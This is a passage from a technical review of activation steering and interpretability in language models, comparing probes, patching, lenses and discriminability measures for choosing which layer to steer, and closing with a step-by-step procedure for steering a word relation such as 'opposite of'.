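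The likely explanation is that each patch at first holds information about its own object. The model needs this information to compute the count, but a probe can't recover the count from a single patch. The count reaches the patches later, after the CLS token has stopped reading from them. Probing object patches would therefore have placed the count in the layers where those patches matter least.

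Later layers can also undo an ablation by copying the relation again. If layer 3 of the toy network refilled the first number whenever it was zero, deleting the relation after layer 2 would not change the output, but swapping it for the opposite relation would.

Researchers call this self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several forms of it. In a well-studied circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence, backup attention heads take over when researchers remove the usual ones. In Chinchilla 7B, whole layers compensated for one another, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect.

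Normalisation accounts for some of the repair. Suppose two heads each write half of the toy network's answer, and the network normalises its final vector. The third number has a normalised size of $3/\sqrt{14}$, or 0.80. Removing one head halves the third number but also shortens the whole vector, so the normalised size is $1.5/\sqrt{7.25}$, or 0.56. The ablation removed half of the answer, but the measured loss is only 30%.

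*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then measures which of the others have become important. A component's importance depends on which others are still working, so removing one layer at a time can't reveal every layer able to supply a relation.

### Directions that later layers respond to

A relation usually affects many directions in the residual stream, and a probe may rely on different directions than the later layers do. The explanations above don't account for this, because they treat the relation as a single component that later layers either use or don't.

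Let $y$ be the output of interest, such as the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "warm", and let $g_l$ be its gradient at layer $l$. The gradient lists how much $y$ changes for a small change in each number of $h_l$. For a small steering vector,

$$y(h_l + \alpha v) \approx y(h_l) + \alpha \, g_l \cdot v, \qquad g_l = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_l}$$

To first order, the effect is the dot product of the vector and the gradient. A vector perpendicular to the gradient therefore has no first-order effect, no matter how well its direction separates two relations.

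In the toy network, $y$ is the final third number. Layer 4 adds 1.5 times the product of the first two numbers, so differentiating gives

$$g_2 = g_3 = (3c,\; 1.5r,\; 1), \qquad g_4 = g_5 = g_6 = (0, 0, 1)$$

The dot product with the relation vector (2, 0, 0) is $6c$ after layers 2 and 3. Adding this to $-3c$ gives $3c$, which flips the answer. From layer 4 onward, the dot product is zero. Because the sign of $6c$ depends on the argument, the same relation vector raises $y$ for one argument and lowers it for the other, as an instruction should, so it can't push towards one fixed answer.

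Even at a layer where the model uses the relation, a probe can also find a direction that has almost no effect on the answer. Suppose layer 2 writes a second copy of the relation, without noise, into a fourth number that no later layer uses, while the first number is slightly noisy. The best probe relies mostly on the fourth number, so steering along its direction does almost nothing. The difference of means, (2, 0, 0, 2), includes both copies, so steering along it still flips the answer.

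The direction of a linear probe is generally $\Sigma^{-1}s$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $s$ is their covariance with the property, so it depends on how the data vary. The most damaging direction to remove is, to first order, the leading eigenvector of the average of $g g^\top$, which depends on the layers above. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) point out in *When and How Long?* that these two directions need not coincide.

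In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A probe could read the dates almost perfectly at layer 1, but removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. A trained search then identified the four directions at the same layer that the model's answers most depended on. Removing those lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. The angle between the two sets of directions was 88 degrees, as expected for two random sets.

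The failed probe ablation is strong evidence that the model didn't depend on the probe's directions. The collapse to zero is less surprising, since the search was designed to find directions with this kind of effect. The gradient explanation has only modest support, because the gradients were just 2.3 degrees closer to the damaging directions than chance would predict. The probe's accuracy also depended very little on what the model had learned, since it predicted dates from Pythia-1.4B with an $R^2$ of 0.956 before the model had any training.

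An angle near 90 degrees proves little by itself, because almost any two directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using questions about invented places. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could tell perfectly whether Gemma-2-2B-it was reading about a real or fake place. The direction that made the model decline to answer was 83 degrees away, and adding the difference of means between fake and real places made the model decline less often.

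The angle turned out not to be a reliable test of whether a behaviour can be steered. The researchers could completely steer the formatting of JSON output, but in that case too, a detection direction built separately from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. Only the effect on the output distinguished the two cases.

### Probes restricted to influential directions

If probes fail because they pick up directions that later layers ignore, then excluding those directions should help. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, each defined by a set of words that express it. Let $t$ be a vector with a 1 for each of those words and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary, $p$ the model's probabilities, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the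 activation. The first-order change in the concept's total probability is

$$t \cdot \Delta p \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\; \sigma_p(t)\; \text{Corr}_p(t, Jv)$$

The standard deviations and the correlation are calculated over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, is how much the vector changes the output. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(t)$, is low when the concept's words have almost no probability in the context, or already have almost all of it. Alignment is how much the change favours the concept's words over others. Interventions with low capacity had 84% less effect, and those with low responsiveness had 95% less. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

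Few directions had much capacity. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probe directions.

The researchers then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. These restricted probes steered better than ordinary ones by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, on a score that combined the concept with fluency. The biggest gains came in early and middle layers. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely on directions with little influence on the output. The restricted probes are less impressive as a steering method, because they often did no better than a plain difference of means.

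The direction that best promotes a concept also changes with the context. In early layers, a direction computed for one text kept less than a tenth of its alignment in another, compared with up to 40% in later layers. The toy network behaves similarly. Before layer 4, promoting the answer +1 means raising the relation for one argument and lowering it for the other, but from layer 4 onwards a single direction works for both. This probably helps explain why vectors for a fixed answer, like Billa's, do best near the output. The low alignment in early layers isn't evidence against locating relations there, because Shafran and Geva measured fixed sets of words.

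Their formula also applies to token positions. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but adding a direction for "green" had a 3.2 times larger first-order effect at the earlier word "green". The direction's alignment was 0.88 there, compared with 0.14 at the last token.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction for each purpose within a single layer. They used a family of directions,

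$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction adjusted to separate the classes, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering. The best steering direction always lay closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. The order was the same in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, so a probe's layer profile and a steering profile usually follow two different directions across the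 layers.

### A lag over training, not over layers

*Lagged Coupling: Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal* (Xun, 2026) compares stages of training, so "before" in its subtitle means earlier in training, not at an earlier layer. Xun studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. At each point, Xun trained a probe at a single chosen site and then steered along the probe's direction.

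After 1,000 training steps, the earliest point tested, the probes were already almost perfect in every model. Steering was no better than adding random vectors in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers worse in four others, all early in training, and helped in only one.

The phrase "before they become causal" overstates the result even as a claim about training, because steering along these directions rarely began to work. The models' own ability to answer did develop later. In the largest model, the score for how well its output separated right from wrong answers rose from 0.52, near chance, to 0.91. The fully trained model must therefore use some internal information to answer, but evidently not through the direction the probe found. Xun's results support the distinction between readable and influential directions, but they don't show which layer to choose.

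### Directions that change with depth

A good steering direction may change within a few layers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking in four models, using nine methods. The cosine similarity between a vector and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers it was close to that of random vectors. But one method still gave 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers.

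The relation vector can change direction between layers even though earlier information persists in the residual stream. If layer 3 of the toy network also wrote the relation into the fourth number, with size 2, the relation vector would change from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 4). The cosine between the two is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, although no information has been lost and the old vector still works.

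*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that the directions for 17 concepts rotate substantially across layers in 29 models, and attributes this to the model assembling each concept over several layers. Noise alone can't explain the rotation, because repeated estimates at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97. But a control in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) makes the assembly explanation doubtful. It compared vectors for mathematical concepts with vectors for "pseudo-concepts", each built from 90 randomly chosen texts. For both kinds, vectors from neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the vectors drifted apart over 10 to 11 layers. The drift therefore seems to be a general property of the residual stream, so a rotating direction isn't evidence that a layer is building a relation.

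The similarities between concepts hardly changed from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. A linear map fitted on three-quarters of the concepts could also predict the directions of the rest at another layer. Using the same texts for every layer inflates both results somewhat. Still, much of the change between layers seems to be a change of coordinates shared by all the concepts. When a vector from layer 10 fails at layer 18, it may be in the wrong coordinates, and a vector computed at layer 18 may still work there.

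### Reading a layer through its effect on the output

The logit lens ignores such changes, because it applies the final output matrix to every layer as though the coordinates were the same throughout. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages the derivatives of the final layer's vectors with respect to a vector at layer $l$:

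$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_l) = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes $J_l$ as a first-order estimate of how an activation will affect the model's later output, and finds that only a small part of it accounts for most of the effect.

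The tuned lens also corrects for changing coordinates, but it is fitted to predict the final output, so, like a probe, it can use correlations with things the model has not yet computed. A derivative measures only the effect of a small change at a given layer.

The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, abstract concepts in the middle, and the next token in the last few layers. The R-lens, a variant that computes the derivatives differently to limit the build-up of errors, makes many concepts readable several layers earlier. At least some of the early noise must therefore come from the J-lens rather than from a lack of content in those layers.

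Averaging can hide a relation. In the toy network, the average gradient after layers 2 and 3 is (0, 0, 1), because $3c$ and $1.5r$ average to zero. An averaged lens would therefore miss the relation at the layers where it determines the answer. In a real model, the lens could still pick up the word "opposite" if the model were likely to output it, but it would tend to miss any part of the relation that acts only in combination with the argument.

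For steps that do correspond to words, experiments with the J-lens show the same sequence as the toy network. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. Anthropic's researchers swapped the directions for intermediate items like France and, separately, the directions for answers like Paris. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports that swapping the intermediate item was much more effective in the middle layers. The difference was less clear in the reviewer's own replication in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts.

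The findings for multi-step arithmetic were more regular. Each intermediate result had its own band of layers, and the bands came in the order the model would need the results. Vectors made from simple differences between average activations gave the same bands, so the order doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers tested only some of the layers, so it's uncertain how sharp the boundaries are.

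## How well each measurement predicts the best steering layer

A full steering sweep of 32 layers at five strengths takes 160 runs through the test prompts, and a person or another model then has to score the outputs. A faster measurement that identified the right layer would save most of this work. Researchers have often used localisation for this purpose, but an early test of the practice, on edits to a model's weights, gave a discouraging result.

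### Causal tracing and edits to weights

ROME, a method for changing single facts, alters one MLP weight matrix so that the model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden", for example. Its developers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, adding noise to the argument's tokens. They averaged the results over many facts and chose layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

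In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts how well ROME can change that fact at the same layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

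They then used regressions to compare two predictors of the score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total only to 94.8%.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for methods and tasks with more room for variation. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most, though still only about 3 points, when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the argument, which is nearly the same task as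 causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have written, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. They note that this fits poorly with the damage that swapping layers does to a model. More generally, they argue that tracing finds where a model carries information, while editing requires knowing where a change would work best.

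The choice of layer probably matters more for steering than for weight editing. ROME optimises each edit to produce the new answer, so the edit can adapt to the layer, whereas a difference-of-means vector is computed directly from the activations at that layer. A weight edit is also permanent, while a steering vector acts only during a run and at the positions the researcher selects. Steering may therefore not work at nearly every layer, as ROME does. ROME's success across layers still shows that evidence for a location needs a separate test before anyone uses it to choose where to intervene.

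### Choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate

Probe accuracy is a common guide to choosing a steering layer. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, ranks layers by probe accuracy and intervenes at the top few. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this approach in three models that take text, audio and images. They steered the models' writing towards emotions such as joy and compared the effect at each layer with a probe's accuracy there. For the Qwen model, they used the accuracy of probes trained on audio or images and tested on text. Each depth in the table is the layer number, counted from zero, divided by the highest layer number.

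| Model | Layers | Best for the probe (depth) | Best for steering (depth) | Correlation across layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

In every model, the probe's best layer was 7 to 10 layers away from the best steering layer. The correlations are positive, though, so the probes had some predictive value. Choosing the first layer where probe accuracy reached 95% of its maximum would have found the best steering layer in Qwen (layer 20), but this is a single case found after the fact.

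Wang and colleagues say the steering band, from 0.48 to 0.74, is the same in every architecture. Three models are little evidence for such a claim, and the evidence from one of them, MiniCPM, is weak. When they steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once, the probability of joy changed by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so its best layer may not mean much.

Other models also have their best layers outside the band. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layers for several behaviours were at depths of about 0.35 to 0.52 in two Llama models and Mistral, but 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Omni is built on Qwen2.5, so its late peak may be a feature of that model family. A fixed depth is a reasonable place to start a sweep in a familiar family, but it is a poor replacement for the sweep.

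The most striking number in Wang and colleagues' work, a 26-fold difference in steering effect, needs care. It comes from these results for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

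The factor of 26 compares steering at four layers (0.549) with steering at one (0.021). With one layer in each case, the ratio is about 7, and even that is unreliable because both intervals include zero. These tests used only 30 prompts. The sweep over all 28 layers used 100 generations per setting and gives better evidence that steering works better at layer 18 than at layer 27. Joy rose by 0.194 at layer 18 and hardly at all in the last three layers.

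Wang and colleagues also proposed a formula for predicting the best steering layer. It multiplies how far the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold by how far the number of remaining layers exceeds a minimum. The formula correctly predicted layer 20 in Qwen and was off by one in Phi-4, where it predicted layer 16. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, but the best was 19. They fitted the threshold and the minimum separately for each model, so two good fits out of three are weak support. The idea is still plausible, because a steering vector needs both something to act on and later layers that can respond to it.

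A probe's scores are often so similar across layers that the highest one is little help in choosing where to steer. Sadeghi and Becker found that, from three-eighths of the model's depth upwards, detection scores for each concept and model varied by at most 0.04 between layers.

In speech recognition, probe accuracy varies widely in how well it predicts the best steering layer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports correlations across layers between a probe's accuracy and the benefit of steering. For speaker sex in the model Whisper, the correlation was near zero, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, it was 0.64, with the best probe at layer 13 and the best steering at layer 12. A researcher cannot tell in advance from the accuracy curve which case applies.

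The best layer for a probe can also be too early for steering. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model represents the expertise of its conversation partner, which it has to infer over several turns. Probe accuracy peaked in the early layers and fell almost to chance before the middle of the network. Patching in a difference in expertise at the probe's best layer barely changed a measurement taken at a fixed late layer. Patching in the same difference past the midpoint had more than ten times as much effect. Part of this advantage may come from the design, since a change made closer to the measurement passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. The experiment also used only one model and artificial dialogues.

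*Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering along a probe's direction at a single layer, chosen for its high probe accuracy, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers. Steering over a range of layers preserved it through to the output. So a failed test at one layer doesn't prove that the layer is in the wrong region.

Even at a fixed layer, a direction that separates two outcomes well may steer poorly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt and a user request that contradicted each other, for example with one asking for JSON and the other for plain text. Among coherent responses, the model followed the system prompt 13.2% of the time without steering. Steering at layer 12 with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to 15.6%.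 Using the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

This comparison is between directions, because all the vectors were added at layer 12. It affects the choice of layer because the layer with the most accurate probe depends on the kind of probe. A difference of means was most accurate at layer 14, a logistic regression at layer 20, and a difference of means corrected for covariance at layer 26.

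These results concern emotions, expertise, instructions and speakers, not relations such as "opposite of", so applying them to relations is an inference. The calendar study supports this inference in one case, because the offset between months was still cleanly represented in late layers where steering it had little effect.

### Looking for the sharpest rise in accuracy

A probe's accuracy rises when new information reaches the activations it reads, so the steepest part of the curve might be more useful than the peak. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used this rule for anger and joy in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. For each layer they calculated

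$$\Delta a_l = a_l - a_{l-1}$$

where $a_l$ is the probe's accuracy, and steered at the three layers with the largest increases. The cost is one small classifier per layer, with no steering runs.

Three people rated 80 steered sentences from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The average rating was 7.29 for steering towards joy and 1.08 for steering towards anger. The joyful sentences were mostly fluent, with a coherence rating of 8.45 out of 10, but the angry ones scored 2.43 for coherence and were largely garbled profanity.

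The vectors clearly changed the tone of the output, but the experiment can't show that the rule chose good layers because it tested no other layers. The rule is also sensitive to noise. The difference between two uncertain accuracies is less certain than either one, and the largest of 79 such differences may be the largest by chance. Choi and Weber used three layers instead of one for this reason.

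### Choosing components by their causal effect

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to choose which attention heads to steer. They steered models to refuse a request, give less flattering feedback, or write in verse. For the verse task, they ran the model on a request for prose, replaced one head's output with its output from when the same request asked for verse, and measured how much more likely the verse response became relative to the prose one. They repeated this for every head and steered those with the largest effects.

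The experiments covered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, three steering methods and 50 pairs of prompts per task. The success rates in the table are averages over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, so they are lower than the best rate each method could reach. The second column gives the average for difference-of-means vectors alone, over the nine combinations of model and task.

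| How the heads were chosen | All steering methods | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Switching heads off | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| At random | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Patching worked better than probes overall, and by a wider margin with the common type of steering vector. But when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with their average on verse prompts, two of the three models produced verse more often with heads chosen by probes than with heads chosen by patching.

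Activation patching needs a separate run for every head. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It predicted the best steering layer equally well, though its estimates are less accurate in the first and last layers.

This is an incomplete guide to choosing a layer. The method ranks heads across the whole network, and the comparison doesn't test whether adding a vector to the residual stream at those heads' layers would also work best. For some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once worked just as well, so precise localisation isn't always necessary.

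### Choosing a layer for each input

The best layer may differ between prompts even when the desired behaviour is the same. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism. They compared layers by steerability, which is how quickly the wanted answer gains on the unwanted one as steering strength increases. On average, the best layer for a single prompt was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

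Using each prompt's best layer would raise average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These are upper limits, because finding a prompt's best layer requires trying every layer on it. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt's text. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the network raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen, gains of 19% and 12%. It also did better than the fixed layer when the researchers reworded the prompts to encourage or discourage the trait.

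This method still requires a sweep of every layer for every training prompt, about 400 for each trait, although choosing a good fixed layer requires a similar sweep. Training the predictor then takes less than a minute, and using it adds less than a second per prompt. For someone steering a relation, the more useful finding may be that the best layer varies. A layer that works for "hot" and "large" might not be the best for "ancient", so a sweep should cover many arguments.

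### Training a vector at every depth

When steering fails at a layer, the vector may be poor or the layer may be unsuitable. Optimising a separate vector for each layer helps tell these apart. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained vectors to make its output match that of a version that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One constant vector at each chosen layer recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

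Steering with a vector at a single layer worked well in the lower and middle layers and poorly near the output. Longer training didn't eliminate the difference, and the gradients were about as large near the output as in the early layers, so a weak training signal can't explain it. Performance in the late layers recovered when the vector's strength could vary with each token's activation. This helped at all four late layers tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not.

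Steering at late layers therefore worked, but only with a vector that could adapt to the input. A constant vector depends on the layers after it to adapt its effect to the input, and few layers remain near the output. This fits the earlier argument that a relation vector has to be added early enough for subsequent layers to apply it.

This is the most demanding method here because it requires a separate training run for each depth and a model to imitate that already has the desired behaviour. It is better suited to finding out why late steering fails than to choosing a layer routinely.

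### Variance share as a guide

Few studies have tested variance share directly. The calendar study is the clearest test for a relation, because the offset's variance share and the effect of steering the offset peaked within about two layers of each other. Most other tests use a related quantity that includes only the variance along the steering vector.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use the discriminability index $d'$. They project every training activation onto the steering vector and compare the distance between the two class averages, $m_+$ and $m_-$, with the spread within the classes:

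$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

With two classes of equal size, the difference between them accounts for a fraction $d'^2/(d'^2 + 4)$ of the variance along this direction. For example, the fraction is 0.69 when $d'$ is 3. Because the fraction increases with $d'$, ranking layers by either measure gives the same order.

The ordinary variance share can behave quite differently from $d'$. In the earlier two-by-two example, the relation's share fell from 1/6 to 1/18 when the argument effect doubled. Along the steering vector, (2, 0, 0), only the relation varies, so its share there is 1 in both cases. A test of $d'$ therefore provides little information about the relation's share of all the variance in a layer.

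Hundia and colleagues tested $d'$ on five behaviours, such as flattery and preference for short-term rewards, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full sweep of layers 10 to 31 with five strengths took 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%. When the models wrote free text instead of choosing an answer, the top three achieved 90% to 100%, depending on how the researchers had built the vector. Calculating $d'$ takes almost no extra computation because it uses activations already collected for the steering vector. Unlike Billa's logit-lens predictor, it doesn't need a known one-word answer.

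These results are good, but the comparison doesn't include random layers or a fixed middle layer, and the sweep never tested the first ten layers. So it is unclear how much of the 83% any reasonable layer would have achieved.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, made the comparison with random layers, and discriminability did no better. They steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the matching answer. Averaged over the models, these were the results with one steered layer:

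| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the matching answer |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Discriminability alone | 76.5% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |

Choosing the layer by discriminability beat choosing at random in only two of the five models. LayerNavigator combines discriminability with a score for how consistently the difference within each pair of examples points in the same direction as the average difference. TopoSteer gives higher scores to layers where these differences are widely spread, and does not measure separation. Both methods beat random choice in all five models, though sometimes by less than 0.2 percentage points.

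The two studies reached different conclusions about how well discriminability predicts the best steering layer, and their designs may explain why. Hundia and colleagues tried five steering strengths at each selected layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept the strength at 1, which can make a good layer look poor if it needs a different strength. Steering also had much smaller effects in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, so even choosing the best layer every time would have improved their results less.

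Cai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the ordinary variance share predicts the best steering layer. The vectors they trained lay mostly outside the directions in which activations vary most, although those vectors were for reasoning tasks rather than relations. The layer where a relation's variance share peaks is a sensible place to begin a sweep, but a low share is a poor reason to leave a layer out.

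### A procedure for steering a relation

The following procedure combines the best-supported methods. The evidence comes from studies of individual steps, mostly on other kinds of behaviour. None of these studies tests the whole procedure on "opposite of".

1. **Decide whether to change the relation or the answer.** To turn synonyms into opposites for any argument, build the vector from prompts that apply both relations to the same arguments. To make the model say "cold" whatever the prompt, contrast prompts by their answer. There is direct evidence for this step from the calendar study, where the offset and the answer worked best at different layers. For relations between words the evidence is indirect, because Nadaf and Billa used different prompts and different measures of success.

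2. **Choose the token position.** The last token is the usual choice for a relation, and the patching experiments on facts and questions support it. They don't show that it is always the best position for steering, and for opposites the relation and the argument may reach the last token at about the same time. If steering there fails, the relation word and the argument are the next positions to try.

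3. **Find where the model uses the relation.** Patch the outputs of attention and the MLP separately at each layer, with pairs of prompts that differ in both relation and argument. Attribution patching can narrow the search cheaply. The support here is moderate. Patching was better than probes for choosing attention heads, but Hase and colleagues' results are a warning against treating the location as the best place to intervene.

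4. **Sweep a few layers around that location.** Five layers with five strengths take 25 runs instead of 160. If the best layer is at the edge of the range, extend the sweep in that direction. It is also worth testing one much earlier layer, since function vectors often work well before the middle. Repeat the sweep with several random vectors of the same length, because in Wang and colleagues' tests a random vector alone changed the outcome by up to 0.1. Short sweeps have direct support from Hundia and colleagues, but they chose the layers by $d'$. Nobody in these studies has compared a short sweep around a patching result with a full sweep for a relation.

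5. **Check side effects on held-out prompts.** Use new arguments and new wording, and include prompts that the vector should leave alone, such as requests for capitals or plurals. Read some of the outputs as well as counting successes. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, the model appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, about twice the normal rate, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. Success on the original prompts may also not carry over. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could reach at least 80% in nearly every task and model, but on new data their rates for reducing flattery fell to between 10% and 30%. The evidence for this step is strong, although it comes from behaviours other than relations.
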